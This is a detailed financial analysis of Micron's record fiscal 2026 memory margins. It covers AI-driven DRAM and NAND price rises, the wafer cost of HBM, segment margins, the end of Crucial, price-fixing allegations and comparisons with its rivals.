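Micron's forecast margin dips because weekly costs grow faster than weekly revenue, which rises 22%, so the dip does not mean that Micron expected prices to fall. The figures do not separate the cost of shipping more bits from the cost of making more expensive ones. If bits did become more expensive to make, HBM is a likely reason, since each bit of it uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. On the September earnings call, Murphy said he expected fiscal Q1 to be the low point for gross margin in fiscal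 2027.

If costs do come to $8.5 billion, revenue of about $65 billion would match the record margin of 87.0%. That is 6% above the forecast, and Micron beat its forecast by more than that in every quarter of fiscal 2026. This holds only if the extra revenue comes from higher prices, as it did in those four quarters, because selling more bits would also raise costs.

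## Tracing the price rises to AI demand and limited supply

In the summer of 2026 Micron charged nearly four times as much per bit of DRAM as it had a year earlier, and nearly five times as much per bit of NAND. Demand from AI data centres for both had risen sharply, while memory makers had little spare factory space and were using a growing share of their total space for HBM.

Memory supply grew in 2026, but demand grew faster. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more bits of both DRAM and NAND in 2026 than in 2025. *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, a Chinese report by 鲍 that includes a transcript of Micron's earnings call, shows that by September the company had raised its growth forecast to the mid-20% range for DRAM and the low-20% range for NAND.

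### What AI data centres buy

AI processors need HBM for its speed. A stack of HBM3E delivers 1.2–1.3 terabytes a second, according to Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. An ordinary DDR5 module delivers 50–100 gigabytes a second. HBM4, the next generation, delivers more than 2 terabytes a second per stack, and Micron began shipping it for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system in March 2026, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Micron put the HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $100 billion by 2028, two years sooner than it had previously forecast.

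AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM, which supplies data to the main processors and stores data that does not fit in HBM. With Micron's 192-gigabyte low-power server modules, a single rack can hold more than 50 terabytes of DRAM, as much as about 4,000 high-end phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Demand for conventional servers rose too. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software, create work for ordinary processors as well as AI chips. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's forecasts, links this work to extra orders from cloud companies for standard server memory. In September 2025 Micron expected the number of servers sold that year to grow by about 10%. Three months later it raised that forecast to the high teens, and it now expects the same growth in both 2026 and 2027.

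The third source of demand is storage for running AI models. A model keeps intermediate results for every word of a conversation so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, and operators move the overflow from HBM and DRAM to SSDs. They are also replacing some hard disks with SSDs. Micron's revenue from data-centre SSDs was nearly $10 billion in the record quarter, more than ten times the figure a year earlier and over two-thirds of its NAND revenue.

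Some of those SSDs took the place of other NAND products. Micron's NAND revenue in the previous quarter was about $9.9 billion, including just over $5 billion from data-centre SSDs, according to AllMind's transcript *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Revenue from its other NAND therefore fell from somewhat less than $5 billion in the spring to a little over $4 billion in the summer, even though average NAND prices rose by about 30% between the two quarters. Unless prices outside the data centre fell, Micron must have sold fewer bits to customers there.

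TrendForce expected the cloud companies' capital spending to grow 98% in 2026, with memory taking 47% of the total. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, $93 of it on memory and $105 on everything else, from processors to buildings. That $105 is only slightly more than they spent in 2025 on everything, including memory. Memory's share is partly a result of high prices, so it is better evidence of how much buyers are willing to pay than of how much memory they need.

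### What each bit of HBM costs in ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same silicon wafers, but a wafer yields far fewer bits as HBM because the vertical connections take up space on each chip and a single bad chip can ruin a stack. According to TrendForce, Micron executive Sumit Sadana said that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of DDR supply.

Take a made-up factory that processes 1,000 wafers a month. Each wafer yields three units of DDR5 or one unit of HBM.

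| Per month | DDR5 only | 200 units of HBM at 3:1 | 200 units of HBM at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers used for HBM | 0 | 200 | 267 |
| Wafers used for DDR5 | 1,000 | 800 | 733 |
| HBM output | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| DDR5 output | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| **Total output** | **3,000** | **2,600** | **2,400** |

If a factory moves 200 of its 1,000 wafers from DDR5 to HBM, and each wafer yields either three units of DDR5 or one of HBM, it loses 600 units of DDR5 to gain 200 of HBM. The supply of DDR5 falls by 20%, although no machines are idle. Even if a denser chip design then raised DDR5 output per wafer by 20%, the remaining 800 wafers would yield 2,880 units, still short of the original 3,000.

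The ratio in the last column rises with each generation of HBM. Micron expects it to exceed four to one for HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, according to *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, an investor-forum summary of one of its calls. The same amount of HBM would then take a third more wafers.

A maker accepts this trade only if HBM sells for at least three times as much per bit, or if it has other reasons to serve the customer. Naji explains that the big makers moved towards HBM because for years it earned more per wafer. By March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, according to Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, quoted in TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). Micron could not simply switch its wafers back, because by December 2025 it had agreed the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply.

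In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) traces shortages across several industries to AI demand for HBM. This fits the DRAM shortage well but explains the NAND shortage only indirectly, because HBM contains no NAND. The boom in SSDs would have tightened the NAND market anyway.

### Why factories could not catch up

Memory makers cut investment during the slump that preceded the AI boom. Fortune describes the usual cycle, in which high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest, the new supply floods the market, prices collapse and manufacturers pull back. Micron's capital spending fell from about $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to under $8 billion in fiscal 2023, when it was losing money. Projects that companies postponed in 2023 would have added to supply in about 2025 and 2026.

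Micron's production cuts lasted even longer in NAND. According to the forum summary, the company was still making about 15% fewer NAND wafers than before in the spring of 2025, and planned to end that fiscal year with 10% less wafer capacity. It expected denser chips to make up for the lost wafers. The plan was sensible for a weak market, but within a year Micron could not meet demand.

Once orders jumped, the main obstacle to making more chips was a lack of space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Micron warned in December 2025 that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in every region. In June 2026 Mehrotra blamed long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and inadequate power supplies. He added that companies were converting NAND cleanrooms to DRAM, which eases the DRAM shortage but worsens the NAND shortage. Liang (2026) reports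 in *Micron* that the company does not expect meaningful new supply until about 2028.

Makers can also get more memory out of an existing building by moving to a denser chip design, called a new node. New nodes have historically supplied much of the growth in bits, and Micron's newest DRAM node, 1-gamma, was due to provide most of the company's growth in 2026. But Mehrotra said each node is more complex to make than the last and adds fewer bits. More of the growth therefore has to come from extra wafers, which need more cleanroom space.

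Memory makers also cannot easily switch production to the products customers want. By autumn 2026, cloud companies were asking for smaller server modules. Makers raised these modules' share of production but could not match the orders because of component shortages, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible wafer production, according to 蘇.

### How a small shortfall can multiply the price

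Suppose buyers want 100 units of memory at $10 each, but factories can deliver only 90. The price rises until buyers give up 10 units. If some of them were planning PC upgrades that can wait, they might drop out at $12, and the price settles there. If every buyer needs the memory to finish a product already promised to customers, perhaps nobody drops out below $40. The shortfall is 10% in both cases, but the price rises 20% in the first and 300% in the second.

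Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. If that elasticity, *e*, stays constant, then:

new price ÷ old price = (units wanted at the old price ÷ units available)^(1/*e*)

| Shortfall | Price rise if *e* = 1 | Price rise if *e* = 0.5 | Price rise if *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 67% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 187% |
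| 15% | 18% | 38% | 408% |

Memory prices could quadruple even if demand grew far less than fourfold. At an elasticity of 0.1, a shortfall of about 12% would be enough to produce Micron's 3.8-fold rise in DRAM prices. At 0.2, it would take a shortfall of about 23%. Both elasticities are assumptions, and nobody can calculate the true shortfall from the price rise without knowing the true elasticity.

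AI companies have good reason to pay higher memory prices. If a $1 million system contains $50,000 of memory, tripling the memory price adds 10% to the bill, while leaving the system unfinished wastes the other $950,000. For a $150 phone with $25 of memory, the same increase adds $50, a third of the phone's price. As one would expect, makers of cheap devices dropped out first. Micron expected the number of PCs and phones sold in 2026 to fall, possibly by more than 10% in each market, even as revenue grew because demand for expensive models held up.

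Server buyers economised too, though less. Cloud companies and server makers moved some machines from 96 or 128 gigabyte modules to 32 or 64 gigabyte ones, according to TrendForce research described in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). Micron said that memory per server was growing more slowly than expected, which was helping the industry ship more servers. Without this switch to smaller modules, prices would presumably have risen further.

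### Contract prices from late 2025 to late 2026

TrendForce estimates how much contract prices will change each quarter. Its DRAM estimate for late 2025 comes from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). The estimates for the next three quarters come from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The latest DRAM and NAND estimates come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The table's NAND figure for late 2025 is an estimate by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, taken from Tom's Hardware's *NAND and DRAM prices surge by up to 20%*.

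| Calendar quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | +15–20% (DigiTimes) | November 2025 (DRAM), September 2025 (NAND) |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% | February 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | March 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | July 2026 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | September 2026 |

All of these are forecasts, some made before the quarter began and others while buyers and sellers were still negotiating, and they can change a lot. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. It raised that to 18–23% at the end of October, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and to 45–50% in November. DigiTimes made its NAND estimate in September, before most of that surge, so it may well be too low.

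Multiplied together, the midpoints put conventional DRAM prices at about 5.3 times their third-quarter 2025 level by the third quarter of 2026, and about 5.9 times by the end of the year. More than half of the increase, measured in multiples, came between October 2025 and March 2026. NAND prices reached about 3.6 times their starting level by the third quarter of 2026 and 4.2 times by the fourth.

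The spring increases partly reflected what TrendForce called catch-up pricing, in which memory makers raised the prices of cheaper products to close the gap with server memory. AI demand therefore raised the prices that PC and phone makers paid, even though they had no AI boom of their own. By July, TrendForce thought these buyers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

Micron's average DRAM price rose about 3.8-fold over the year, compared with 5.3-fold in the TrendForce series. Nearly all of that gap opened in the first two quarters, when Micron's average roughly doubled while TrendForce's estimates imply a 2.8-fold rise. From March 2026 the two changed at almost the same rate. Micron had settled some contracts early, and its average includes HBM, whose price it had fixed for the year. Its quarters also end about a month before calendar quarters, so it recorded part of each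 price jump in the following quarter.

Price ceilings in multi-year contracts also began to slow the rise in average prices. Several US cloud companies had signed such contracts by July, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). The ceilings affected SK hynix more than Micron, which was selling a growing share of expensive server DRAM, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis*.

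Micron's NAND prices rose about 4.9-fold, compared with 3.6-fold in the tracker. The most likely reason is its shift to data-centre SSDs. In the record quarter, its NAND prices rose 30%, at least twice the 10–15% that TrendForce had forecast for the whole market.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that DRAM price rises had slowed sharply even though shortages were getting worse. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters. Those makers plan to produce more, so the figure more plausibly describes the supply left for smaller buyers than total output. A week later Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, quoted suppliers as saying that NAND prices could rise no further.

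At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce kept its forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In December, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relayed a report of a larger increase at Samsung. HBM and server DRAM led that increase, so it is not directly comparable with the forecast for conventional DRAM.

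### Stockpiling and double ordering

In a shortage, buyers may order more than they use, which can make demand look stronger than it is. One way they do this is double ordering. A company that needs 100 units and expects suppliers to deliver only 70% of any order has a reason to order 143, and the extra 43 disappear from the order book as soon as supply improves. Buyers may also stockpile, which involves real purchases that they store for later.

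Even modest stockpiling can strain a tight market. If every buyer added one week of stock in a single quarter, they would need about 8% more memory that quarter, about twice the growth in the industry's DRAM shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

There is good evidence that phone and PC makers stockpiled memory. Phone brands accepted suppliers' quotes almost unconditionally in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. By the third quarter they were bargaining hard, and TrendForce expected high inventories and weak sales to slow price rises further. PC makers expected costlier components to hurt laptop sales, but they kept buying heavily in the fourth quarter because they feared worse shortages in 2027.

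Cloud companies also bought ahead. In September 2025, DigiTimes reported that they were buying aggressively because of the shortage itself. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that memory was stockpiled. The move to smaller modules suggests that the companies did not have large stocks of the bigger ones, though a company might also switch just to save money.

Stockpiling probably made prices rise faster in early 2026, but it does not explain the whole year's increase. Phone makers had large inventories by the summer, yet TrendForce still expected phone memory prices to rise 8–13% in the third quarter because suppliers were moving capacity to servers and HBM. If stockpiling had been the main cause, prices should have started to fall in the market with the largest stockpiles.

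The evidence for "real" AI demand comes from server sales, SSD revenue and capital spending, which all measure how much equipment companies install. Companies may be installing more than their customers will use. If so, the 2026 shortage would still be genuine, but the demand behind it could be temporary.

### Restraint by three suppliers

The three big DRAM makers may have kept supply short on purpose. On 25 June 2026, US consumers filed a proposed class action accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring to fix the supply and price of DRAM. They allege that the companies cut production together, "coordinated a pivot to HBM" and withdrew from older types of DRAM, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), which quotes the complaint. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) dates the alleged restriction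 as far back as 2022 and puts the resulting price rise at about 700% over four years.

The plaintiffs point in particular to Micron's retreat from Crucial, its consumer memory brand, at a time of record prices. FNNews (2026) reports that they want the court to order an end to the supply controls and award triple damages.

Micron had earlier attributed that retreat to Crucial's lower margins and AI customers' demand for memory. In June, it told investors that the wider shortage was due to a lack of cleanrooms and the other construction problems described above. These are public statements, not a defence filed in court, and the plaintiffs' allegations remain unproven.

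The industry's history makes the accusation easier to believe. The US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation into DRAM makers in 2002. Several companies and twelve individuals pleaded guilty to price-fixing and paid more than $730 million in fines, while Micron co-operated in exchange for amnesty, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). The companies that pleaded guilty included Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix.

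In later private cases, the law firm Hagens Berman won a $345 million settlement in 2006, but a federal court in California dismissed its 2018 suit over the price rises of 2016–2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

TweakTown's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron are being sued* points out that the plaintiffs have to prove collusion. High prices and a concentrated industry are not enough to win such a case. US law generally allows a company to decide independently to build less, even if it sees its rivals doing the same and expects all of them to profit. After the severe slump of 2023, three cautious companies could have caused much the same shortage without communicating.

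Some evidence supports the plaintiffs. TrendForce estimates that Micron's DRAM shipments fell by about 4% in the last quarter of 2025, just as prices rose sharply (I-Connect007, *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*). If a company were holding back finished chips, its inventory would usually grow, and Micron's fell by $150 million between August and November. That decline doesn't rule out deliberate underproduction, which would not add to inventory. But Micron raised its planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to about $20 billion in December 2025, and by July 2026 all three makers were adding capacity, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

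NAND prices also rose several-fold, even though more companies make NAND than DRAM. A DRAM conspiracy alone would not produce that rise, whereas demand from AI data centres would affect both. This comparison is only a rough check, because the three accused companies also make NAND and some NAND cleanrooms were converted to DRAM.

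## Comparing the margins of Micron's four business units

In fiscal Q4 2026, the Micron unit that sells HBM for AI processors had the lowest margin of the company's four business units, even though Micron owes its record margin to the AI boom. A year earlier, the HBM unit's margin had been well above those of the other three. The unit that supplies phone and PC makers had the highest operating margin in fiscal Q4 2026, although it shipped less memory than in the spring.

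### What each unit sells

Micron divides its business mainly by customer:

- Cloud Memory sells DRAM to the largest cloud companies, and HBM to all data-centre customers.
- Core Data Center sells DRAM to companies that build servers, and SSDs to all data-centre customers, including the cloud companies.
- Mobile and Client sells DRAM and NAND to makers of phones and PCs ("client" is the industry's word for a PC).
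- Automotive and Embedded sells both to carmakers, industrial companies and makers of consumer electronics.

The revenue and gross margins below come from 财联社 and the operating margins from Tom's Hardware.

| Fiscal Q4 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | $16.3bn | 83% | $13.5bn | 76% |
| Core Data Center | $18.0bn | 90% | $16.2bn | 85% |
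| Mobile and Client | $13.1bn | 90% | $11.8bn | 88% |
| Automotive and Embedded | $6.8bn | 84% | $5.7bn | 79% |
| **Micron (adjusted)** | **$54.2bn** | **87.0%** | **$47.2bn** | **82.3%** |

Before rounding, the four units' gross profits add up to about $47.25 billion, or 87.1% of revenue. Micron reported 87.0%, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding the unit margins to whole numbers. Adding up the units' operating income the same way gives a margin of 82.3%, which matches Micron's adjusted operating margin rather than the 80.7% it reported under GAAP. The unit margins therefore seem to leave out stock-based pay.

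Core Data Center has grown fastest. Its revenue was $1.58 billion a year earlier, according to 박, about a third of Cloud Memory's. In the record quarter it grew 56%, or about $6.5 billion. Micron's sales of data-centre SSDs rose by nearly $5 billion that quarter, so storage accounted for most of the growth.

Mobile and Client has the same gross margin as Core Data Center, so their operating margins differ because of operating expenses. These expenses were about 2% of revenue at Mobile and Client, 5% at Core Data Center and 7% at Cloud Memory. Cloud Memory's operating expenses were about $1.1 billion, and Mobile and Client's were about $0.3 billion.

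### Why Cloud Memory went from first to last

In fiscal Q4 2025, Cloud Memory had an operating margin of 48%, compared with 29% at Mobile and Client, 25% at Core Data Center and 20% at Automotive and Embedded. Over the next year, Cloud Memory's margin rose 28 percentage points, while the other units' margins each rose 59 or 60.

Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a margin that starts high has less room to rise. The ratio of price to production cost has no such limit. BitcoinMiningStock's *Micron Technology, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives each unit's gross margin for the quarter to November 2025 and its rise from the quarter before. Subtracting the rise from the margin gives each unit's approximate starting margin.

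| | Gross margin, Q4 2025 | Gross margin, Q4 2026 | Price ÷ cost, Q4 2025 | Price ÷ cost, Q4 2026 | Rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 60% | 83% | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.4-fold |
| Core Data Center | 41% | 90% | 1.7 | 10 | 5.9-fold |
| Mobile and Client | 36% | 90% | 1.6 | 10 | 6.4-fold |
| Automotive and Embedded | 31% | 84% | 1.4 | 6.3 | 4.3-fold |

Cloud Memory's prices rose less, probably mainly because of HBM. In the summer of 2025, HBM was Micron's premium product and lifted the unit's margin. But Micron had fixed its 2026 HBM prices in advance, while it raised ordinary DRAM prices at each round of contract talks.

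The units' ranking by margin changed quickly. Micron's June 2026 release shows that Cloud Memory already had a lower margin than Mobile and Client in the quarter to February 2026, when DRAM prices jumped.

Micron does not publish a margin for HBM, but Cloud Memory's 83% margin allows a rough estimate. If the unit's ordinary DRAM earned 90%, the same as the products of Core Data Center and of Mobile and Client, HBM must have earned less than 83%. How much less depends on HBM's share of the unit's revenue, which is assumed in the table below. The last column doubles the HBM price and keeps its cost unchanged.

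| HBM's share of Cloud Memory revenue | HBM revenue | Implied HBM gross margin | Margin if the HBM price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2.4bn | 43% | 72% |
| 25% | $4.1bn | 62% | 81% |
| 50% | $8.1bn | 76% | 88% |

The lower shares look more realistic. Micron's estimates imply an HBM market of about $50 billion in 2026 if growth is steady. If Micron has a fifth of that market, in line with its share of all DRAM, its HBM sales would average about $2.5 billion a quarter. Sales were probably above that average by the summer, because Micron was increasing HBM shipments throughout the year.

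These margins may be too low, because price ceilings in some cloud companies' contracts may have kept the margin on Cloud Memory's ordinary DRAM below 90%. HBM would then account for less of the gap.

In 2026, a 62% margin meant that HBM was using wafers that could have earned more as ordinary DRAM, although such a margin would be excellent in most industries. Micron kept making HBM partly because it had signed contracts to deliver it. It also wants its share of HBM sales to match its share of DRAM as a whole, to balance supply across its markets, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产，机器人或催生下一个超级周期*. A company that left HBM whenever DDR5 paid better would also struggle to win back the processor makers, which are slow to switch suppliers.

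### HBM prices for 2027 and the dip in the forecast

Micron has agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM supply, at prices well above those of 2026. On the September earnings call, Mehrotra said this would narrow the gross margin gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to the transcript 鲍 published in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*.

Micron did not say that the gap would close. To close it by raising the HBM margin from 62%, as in the middle row of the table, to 90%, the HBM price would have to be 3.8 times as high, if production costs stayed the same.

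The timing helps explain why Micron forecast that its company-wide margin would fall from 87.0% to 86.25% in fiscal Q1 2027, even though it expected revenue to rise. That quarter ended on 3 December 2026, so Micron sold HBM at 2026 prices throughout. HBM was also becoming a larger part of the business. In the record quarter, HBM revenue grew faster than Micron's total revenue, which rose 31%, while Cloud Memory revenue as a whole grew only 18%.

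When a less profitable product makes up a growing share of sales, the average margin falls even if every product makes money. Micron's forecast implies that weekly revenue would rise by about $0.86 billion and weekly production costs by about $0.15 billion. The extra revenue would therefore have a gross margin of about 83%, which would add to profit but lower the average margin.

HBM is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If we use the middle row again and keep the margin on everything else unchanged, HBM revenue would have to grow from $4.1 billion to about $6.3 billion in one quarter to lower the company's margin to 86.25%. Growth of more than 50% is possible while a new generation is entering mass production. But ordinary DRAM prices were still rising, which should have raised the margin on everything else, so HBM would have had to grow even faster to offset that.

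Costs at new plants may account for some of the rest. Micron expects its HBM packaging plant in Singapore to begin production in early 2027 and its first new Idaho factory to produce wafers by mid-2027. It has to pay for staff and equipment at both plants before it can sell what they make. Micron's habit of forecasting cautiously may also explain part of the difference.

杨 reports in *美光Q4营收增近四倍、Q1指引超预期，但毛利率指引逊色，盘后先涨后跌* that Murphy expected the margin to rise again in the remaining quarters of fiscal 2027, although prices would climb more slowly. The new HBM prices fit this forecast because they should start affecting the margin in January, a month into fiscal Q2.

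### Fewer chips for phones and PCs, at a higher margin

On 2 October Tom's Hardware reported that Micron "has an 88% margin on consumer memory". That figure is the operating margin of the Mobile and Client unit, whose gross margin was 90%. "Consumer memory" is a loose description, because the unit sells mainly to companies that build phones and PCs, and few of its chips reach shoppers as separate products.

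Core Data Center contributed more to Micron's 87% gross margin than the unit Tom's Hardware called the largest contributor. Both units had a 90% margin, but Core Data Center had $4.9 billion more revenue.

Mobile and Client was the only unit to ship less memory in the record quarter, but its gross profit still rose. In the spring, it had revenue of about $11.5 billion and a gross margin of 87%, so its memory cost about $1.5 billion to make. In the summer, revenue was $13.1 billion and the margin 90%, which puts production costs at about $1.3 billion. The unit took in $1.6 billion more from selling less memory and spent roughly $0.2 billion less making it, which raised gross profit by $1.8 billion.

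The change over a full year is much larger. Production costs are a rough guide to volume, but a better one than revenue when prices are rising this fast.

| Production costs | Fiscal Q4 2025 | Fiscal Q4 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | $1.8bn | $2.8bn | about +50% |
| Core Data Center | $0.9bn | $1.8bn | about +95% |
| Mobile and Client | $2.4bn | $1.3bn | about −45% |
| Automotive and Embedded | $1.0bn | $1.1bn | about +10% |

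Micron spent nearly 50% more on memory for cloud companies than a year earlier and almost twice as much on Core Data Center's products, while its spending on memory for phones and PCs fell by 45%. Some of that fall reflects cheaper production. Nearly half of Mobile and Client's revenue in the record quarter came from Micron's newest DRAM design, 1-gamma, according to 鲍, and a denser design normally lowers the cost of each bit. But a 45% saving from cheaper production alone would be extraordinary, especially in a quarter with an extra week, so Micron must have moved a good deal of its output from phones and PCs to data centres.

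Phone makers now compete with data centres for LPDDR memory, which Micron also uses in its SOCAMM server modules. Revenue from those modules more than doubled in the record quarter, 财联社 reports. Micron has little reason to sell LPDDR to a phone maker for less than a server customer would pay, so phone makers either pay prices set largely by AI demand or go without.

The unit's ratio of price to cost rose about 6.4-fold over the year, while TrendForce's contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 5.3-fold, so market prices explain most of the unit's gain. Lower production costs and a shift towards expensive phones and PCs could account for the rest.

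### The end of Crucial

Micron sold memory modules and SSDs to the public under the Crucial brand for 29 years. In December 2025 it announced that it would leave that business, but would keep shipping Crucial products to shops and online retailers until the end of February 2026 and would continue to honour warranties. Sadana said the decision would improve supply for larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets.

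Micron gave up Crucial, its consumer brand, shortly before memory for phones and PCs became so profitable. Crucial was a retail business, with packaging, advertising and thousands of small customers to support. Micron avoids those costs by selling the same chips to large customers, such as phone makers that order them by the million. In a shortage, it could be confident of finding buyers for every chip it took away from Crucial.

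The margins were also different when Micron made the decision. In the quarter to November 2025, Mobile and Client had a gross margin of 54%, against 66% at Cloud Memory, according to BitcoinMiningStock. Those figures made moving chips towards the cloud the obvious choice, but it was no longer obvious by the summer. Retail prices had also risen by then, though nobody outside Micron can say what Crucial would have earned.

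People can still buy memory upgrades from brands such as Kingston and Corsair, which assemble modules from chips made by Micron and its rivals. Those brands have to compete with cloud companies and phone makers for chips.

### Who pays

Phone and PC makers pay Micron's prices and pass on what they can to their customers. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. It also expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year and to fall again in 2027. Android Authority (2026) reported the forecast on 3 December in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

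IDC's two phone figures imply that total spending on smartphones will rise by about 11% (1.29 × 0.86 ≈ 1.11). This fits Micron's view that revenue in the PC and phone markets would grow in 2026 despite lower unit sales. Micron's own revenue from those markets grew far more, to 3.5 times its year-earlier level in the record quarter. Memory is therefore taking a larger share of what people spend on their devices.

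The average price can rise just because fewer cheap phones are sold, so the 29% does not mean that the same phone costs 29% more. If a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $600, the average price is $375. If it sells only three of the cheap phones, the average rises 15% to $431, though neither price has changed.

Cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down two-thirds from 533 million in 2025. A phone that sold for $150 with $25 of memory inside would cost $250 if memory became five times as expensive and the maker passed on the full increase. The maker can fit less memory, or it can raise the price or drop the model, either of which removes the phone from the under-$200 range. The shortage therefore hurts people who can afford only a basic phone the most.

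Higher memory prices affect expensive phones less because memory is a smaller part of their price. Micron concentrates on premium phones and PCs, whose makers are adding AI features that need more memory.

IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. A phone maker without such an agreement has to compete for the rest.

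## Comparing the record with rivals and past memory cycles

Micron's record margin largely reflected an industry-wide boom. SK hynix, Kioxia and Sandisk all had operating margins of about 80% in the summer of 2026, close to Micron's 81%, and Samsung's chip division earned far more than Micron. But the boom was larger than any before it. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in 2026, compared with 61% in the best quarter of its 2018 boom.

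### Micron's rivals in the same summer

The closest match to Micron's record quarter is its rivals' July–September quarter, which ended about four weeks later. Prices were still rising, so the later dates make the rivals' results look slightly better in comparison.

SK hynix and Samsung lead their announcements with operating profit, while Micron and Sandisk emphasize gross margin. Micron's 87% is a gross margin and SK hynix's 80% is an operating margin, so comparing them directly makes Micron look much further ahead than it was. The table below lists the two measures separately.

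| Company | Quarter in 2026 | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Micron** | 29 May–3 Sep | 86.8% | 81% | 32% |
| SK hynix | Jul–Sep | – | 80% | 47% |
| Samsung, chip division | Jul–Sep | – | 72% | 21% |
| Kioxia | Jul–Sep | about 83% (estimate) | 80% | 19% |
| Sandisk | 4 Jul–2 Oct | 85.1% | 80% | – |
| Nvidia | 27 Jul–25 Oct | 74.8% | 67% | 63% |

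Micron's and Nvidia's figures are GAAP, and Sandisk's are adjusted. The two Korean companies and Kioxia use international accounting rules. Micron's adjusted margins, which compare more fairly with Sandisk's, were 87.0% gross and 82.3% operating.

SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, as 杨 (2026) reports in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Its gross margin may have been higher than Micron's. That would be true if its operating expenses were more than about 7% of revenue, compared with 6% at Micron.

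A year earlier, SK hynix had been well ahead, with an operating margin of 47%, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*. SK hynix is the largest supplier of HBM, which was the premium product in 2025 but earned less than ordinary DRAM by the spring of 2026. If SK hynix fixed its HBM prices in advance, as Micron did, it had less to gain from the jump in DRAM prices.

Net profit is a poor basis for comparing the two companies. SK hynix's net profit was 39.8 trillion won, which was 38% of revenue and less than half its operating profit. Tax at a little over a quarter of profit would explain about half of the gap between operating and net profit, so the rest must have come from items outside the main business, such as investments or currency movements. In the same quarter of 2025, such items lifted SK hynix's net profit above its operating profit.

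### Samsung's memory business

Samsung does not report profit for memory alone. Its chip division, which also designs processors and makes chips for other companies, had an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Memory accounted for 140.7 trillion won of that revenue, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*.

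If the division's other businesses broke even, memory earned the whole 106.5 trillion won, an operating margin of 76%. For memory to match Micron's 81%, the other businesses would have had to lose about 7 trillion won on revenue of 6.4 trillion. That is hard to believe, especially since 박 says contract chipmaking results improved. Samsung's memory margin was therefore probably several points below Micron's.

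The division's 21% margin a year earlier, calculated from fnnews (2025), is a weaker guide to memory's margin because memory was a smaller part of the division then and the other businesses affected the total more.

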